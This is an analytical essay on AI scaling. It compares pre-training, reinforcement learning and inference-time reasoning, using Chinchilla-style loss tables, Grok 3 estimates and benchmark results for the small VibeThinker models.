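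The reasoning curve in the invented example shows how easily this happens. Its scores at x = 22, 23 and 24 are 3.9, 8.3 and 16.8. A curve with K = 0.89, x0 = 24.76 and a ceiling of 50 instead of 100 gives 3.9, 8.6 and 16.9 at the same points. Ordinary benchmark noise would hide the difference. By x = 28, the first curve has reached 83 and the second 47.

Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's Law to people who don't understand what drives a trend. This is the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it already has. Rapid scaling had lasted seven years, counting from 2019, so the median estimate is seven more. Under the same rule, the chance of at least two more years is 7/(7 + 2), or 78%. Anyone who predicts an earlier end should have a model of the causes and be able to explain where other forecasts went wrong.

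Zhang does offer a cause, the scarcity of reasoning in ordinary text, and developers can respond by changing the training text or moving to RL. His account therefore doesn't require progress as a whole to stop. The essay's example of airspeed records fits it well, since jets replaced propellers when propellers reached their limit. But the record eventually stalled at about 3,500 km/h, when nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor, so a new S-curve depends on people finding and funding a new technology.

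His account cannot supply a date, because neither Bai's summary nor the digest gives measured values for K, x0 or Pmax. It is also easy to fit to events afterwards, since any slowdown can count as the end of one curve and any acceleration as the start of another. A stricter test would fix the prediction in advance. The repaired formula implies that doubling the share of reasoning text improves a model's reasoning score as much as quadrupling its compute. A developer could train two models with the same compute, double the share of reasoning text in one, and see whether it scores as well on reasoning as an ordinary model trained with four times the compute.

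## Grok 3, February 2025: which kind of scaling pays best

In his R1 essay, Zhang called ordinary pre-training an inefficient way to obtain reasoning. The same month, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3 after a great deal of pre-training. Musk said it took ten times the compute of Grok 2, and Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* infers that it ran on a cluster of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Grok 3 Scales Up*, the reasoning version of Grok 3 scored 85% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, while OpenAI's o3-mini scored 80%.

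*Do Scaling Laws Still Hold?* (NewBeeNLP) and *Does Scaling Law Still Hold for Grok 3?* (Architect) summarize what appears to be the same Chinese essay about why xAI would take this route. Neither names Zhang, so his authorship is unconfirmed.

Zhang argues that pre-training still works when new text is scarce, but that it brings the smallest improvement for the same compute. Inference brings the largest, followed by RL. But RL may achieve more with a larger base model, and inference may achieve more after better RL, so a developer could have good reason to enlarge the base model again once RL and inference level off. Zhang's R1 essay supports this ranking only in preferring RL to more ordinary text as a source of reasoning.

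### The guess at Grok 3's size

Zhang guesses that Grok 3 has 200 to 500 billion parameters, based on Musk's figure of a tenfold increase in compute. Because compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, xAI could have roughly tripled both, taking the training data from about 10 to 30 terabytes. If xAI had found less than 20 terabytes, it would have had to make the model four or five times as large to use up the compute.

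Neither digest gives a size for Grok 2, so these multiples alone can't tell us Grok 3's size. Working backwards from the range gives Grok 2 about 65 to 100 billion parameters. The calculation counts only the parameters that a model uses for each token, so if Grok 3 was a mixture-of-experts model, its total could be several times higher.

### Enlarging a model without new text

The Chinchilla formula can test the claim about poor value. The table starts from a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, whose predicted loss is 1.857. Each row uses ten times the compute of the one before.

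| Increase in compute | Parameters, with text fixed at 15 trillion tokens | Fall in loss | Parameters and tokens, if both grow | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tenfold | 700 billion | 0.045 | 221 billion, 47 trillion | 0.050 |
| Second tenfold | 7 trillion | 0.021 | 700 billion, 150 trillion | 0.035 |
| Third tenfold | 70 trillion | 0.009 | 2.2 trillion, 474 trillion | 0.025 |

The formula supports the essay. Enlarging the model alone keeps lowering the loss, but it helps less and less compared with enlarging the model and the data together. Even an infinitely large model would lower the loss by only 0.083 on the fixed text, slightly less than the 0.085 from two steps with matching data. But enlarging both is also limited, because 474 trillion tokens is more than Epoch AI's central estimate of all usable public text.

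At the first step, a shortage of new text appears to reduce the gain from scaling very little, but that depends on the starting point. With the same initial compute but 20 tokens per parameter, the starting model would have 229 billion parameters and be trained on 4.6 trillion tokens. Making only the model ten times larger would then lower the loss by 0.030, compared with 0.050 if the model and the data both grew.

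The small differences in the table deserve little weight. The starting model has more than four times as many parameters as the largest model in the Chinchilla experiments and is trained on thirty times as much text. The published constants also don't match the 20-token rule. For the starting compute of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, they give an optimum of about 95 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens, or 117 tokens per parameter. The formula also assumes that a model trains on each piece of text once, but a developer short of data could repeat some of it.

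Google's experience suggests that pre-training was still improving models in late 2025. *The Scaling Wall Was A Mirage* (Tunguz, 2025) reports that Oriol Vinyals, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, credited Gemini 3's improvement to better pre-training and post-training. Vinyals said the gap between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 was as big as Google had ever seen, and that there were no walls in sight.

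Vinyals was promoting his employer's product, and he credited both stages without saying how much each contributed. Tunguz also writes that both models have one trillion parameters. If so, the gain came from something other than a larger model, such as better data or training methods. That is good news for pre-training, but it doesn't show that the option in the table's second column is worth the resources it requires.

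### A longer answer or a larger model

"The same compute" is hard to define across the three axes. A developer pays for pre-training and RL once but for inference every time somebody asks a question, so a fair comparison has to include the cost of running the model.

Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP for a 1,000-token answer and 1.4 × 10^15 for a 10,000-token answer. A model with 700 billion parameters also needs 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP for a 1,000-token answer, but training it on the same 15 trillion tokens would take 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP more than training the smaller model. If ten times as much reasoning improves an answer as much as a tenfold larger model would, the developer avoids all of that extra training. This is a reason to rank scaling inference above scaling pre-training, at least for problems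 on which longer reasoning helps.

Xu and colleagues list scores that give some idea of which problems those are. Their comparison for the 1.5-billion-parameter model VibeThinker includes two commercial models, each with long reasoning off and on.

| Model | Long reasoning | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | off | 48.2 | 33.9 | 81.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | on | 76.0 | 69.2 | 79.6 |
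| Gemini 2.5 Flash | off | 61.3 | 46.6 | 71.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | on | 80.4 | 72.0 | 82.8 |

Long reasoning doubled Claude's score on the 2025 mathematics exam but barely changed its score on the science questions. Gemini improved on both, but much more in mathematics. Most of these scores come from other publications and the test conditions may differ, so small gaps mean little. But the gaps in mathematics are large enough to suggest that no single ranking of scaling axes holds for every task.

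Counting operations also understates the resources that long answers need. To produce each new token, a model reads back stored information about all the earlier ones, so an answer ten times as long needs roughly a hundred times as much of this reading. *Kinetics*, a study of models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, accounts for memory access and concludes that earlier work greatly overestimated how effective small models are. It finds that inference compute helps more in models above a certain size, which agrees with the essay's view that the benefit of inference depends on the underlying model.

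### Are RL and inference separate axes?

In February 2025, Li Wei doubted that RL and inference have separate growth curves. In his view, RL trains a model to write long chains of thought, which is why it uses more compute at inference. He therefore expected RL and inference to share one S-curve and pre-training to follow another.

Sceptics of RL made a related argument later that year. They held that RL improves answers of a fixed length only modestly, and that most of its benefit comes from making much longer chains of thought useful. If so, a developer would pay for RL once and then for longer answers whenever people used the model. On this view, the kinds of scaling that the essay ranks first and second are parts of a single method, which costs more than RL alone.

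The large differences between the two modes in the table fit this argument, but they can't show how much of the gain comes from RL. As Xu and colleagues point out, large models without a long chain of thought have also had extensive RL on mathematics and code. Comparing successive model generations is no better, because the base model and the rest of post-training usually change too. A cleaner experiment would compare several versions of a model saved during one RL run, giving each the same number of tokens for its answer.

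RL doesn't always lengthen answers, either. Xu and colleagues added an RL stage called Long2Short to the 3-billion-parameter VibeThinker, and report that it removed redundant tokens from mathematical reasoning without lowering accuracy. A developer can also train a model on the output of long reasoning, as DeepSeek did with R1's answers, so some of the compute spent on inference can lead to a lasting improvement.

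Li's other objection was about control. He said R1's users could turn its reasoning on but couldn't make it reason for longer, and by his account Zhang accepted this. Li also pointed out that a company can pre-train a model for months without slowing down its answers, whereas a longer chain of thought makes every user wait longer.

He partly changed his mind within weeks, after using Deep Research, an OpenAI feature that searches the web and writes a report. Li Wei said in March that o3-mini normally took a minute or two, but that with Deep Research on it could take up to ten minutes and gave a different result. He called this a precursor of inference scaling and could imagine models spending hours or days on a project.

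This evidence was weaker than he thought. Deep Research first asked the user several questions about the task and then collected new material from the web. The added information may have improved the report as much as the longer reasoning did. Li also assumed that both cases used the same model.

The adjustable settings that OpenAI and Anthropic introduced around that time answer Li's objection about control more directly. By November 2025 these settings were common enough that Xu and colleagues listed o3-mini and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B at "medium". Users still had to wait, so his objection about delay stands for everyday questions.

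For very hard questions, a long wait matters less. In February, Li Wei had expected supporters of reasoning models to argue that a week of computation would be worthwhile for a problem like the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He replied that nobody had shown language models could solve such problems, and that extreme cases could not establish a general scaling law.

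The first reply is now out of date. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

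Li's second reply still holds. Claude combines pre-training, RL and long reasoning at inference, so nobody can credit the proof to just one of them. Claude also had human help. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. One proof doesn't show how the chance of success would have changed with a smaller base model, less RL or less time to reason. Finding that out would take repeated attempts on enough problems to draw a curve, changing only one of these factors at a time.

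### Does RL need a large base model?

The essay's hypothesis to explain xAI's spending is that a larger base model would be inefficient by itself, but worthwhile if it raised what RL could achieve afterwards. The RL experiments by Khatri and colleagues support this, since their larger model overtook the smaller one with less RL compute. Grok 3's own results give it less support, since *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that the reasoning version of Grok 3 mini scored 84% on GPQA, one point below the full model.

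Zhang's own team has produced some of the best evidence against the need for a large base model. Xu and colleagues built VibeThinker-1.5B from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model that Alibaba had pre-trained mostly on mathematics. They first fine-tuned it on worked solutions, saving copies along the way. For each of four fields (algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics), they picked the copy most likely to get at least one right answer in several attempts, and then averaged the parameters of the four copies. They wanted a model with many different ways of attacking a problem, because RL can only strengthen approaches the model already tries.

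The team then ran RL with the same group comparison that DeepSeek used, but gave most weight to problems that the model solved about half the time:

w = exp(−λD), where D = p ln(p/0.5) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.5)

Here p is the share of correct answers in the group, and λ sets how sharply the weight falls as p moves away from one half. The training procedure multiplies each A_i by w. With λ = 1, a problem the model solves in 8 of 16 attempts gets a weight of 1, one it solves in 4 gets 0.88, and one it solves only once gets 0.63.

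Post-training took about 3,900 hours of chip time, which the team priced at $7,800. They put the cost of post-training DeepSeek R1 at $294,000. Neither figure includes pre-training the base model.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, before post-training | 1.5 billion | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 16.4 |
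| VibeThinker-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 74.4 | 50.4 | 55.9 | 46.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 70.0 | 41.7 | 65.9 | 71.5 |

VibeThinker beat a model more than 400 times its size in mathematics, but fell 10 points behind in programming and 25 behind on the science questions. The team argues that the base model cannot have memorized the two mathematics contests, because Alibaba released it in September 2024 and both took place in 2025. Test questions could still have leaked into the later post-training data, so the team removed training examples that shared a run of ten words with a test.

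The model also takes little compute to run. By the same count of operations as before, a 40,000-token answer, the longest the team allowed, takes about 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP, less than a 1,000-token answer from a 70-billion-parameter model. The comparison leaves out memory access, and according to *Kinetics*, that omission makes small models look better than they are.

These results rule out a strong version of the essay's claim, since they show that a developer does not need hundreds of billions of parameters to reach R1's early-2025 level in competition mathematics. They don't contradict the essay's claim that a larger base model raises the ceiling. Testing that would require training models of several sizes with the same data and method, but R1 came from a different team that used a different method. The table also combines the effects of fine-tuning and RL. DeepSeek's experiments with a small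 Qwen model suggest that imitating good solutions may explain much of VibeThinker's performance.

The 3-billion-parameter successor from June 2026 came closer to the largest open models. Xu and colleagues report 94.3% on AIME 2026, about the same as DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters. Scores that high leave little room for a larger model to show an advantage. On IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 harder problems, the small model scored 76.4, against 78.3 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 82.5 for GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters. An inference method that checks the separate claims in an answer raised the small model's score to 80.6, but the larger models' scores in the comparison don't use this method.

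The successor also learned from stronger models. The team had these "teachers" write several solutions to each problem, and for newly generated problems it took the teachers' most common answer as the correct one. A small model trained this way doesn't need a large base of its own, but someone still has to build capable teachers. If a larger base does help RL produce better teachers, small models would benefit from that larger base too.
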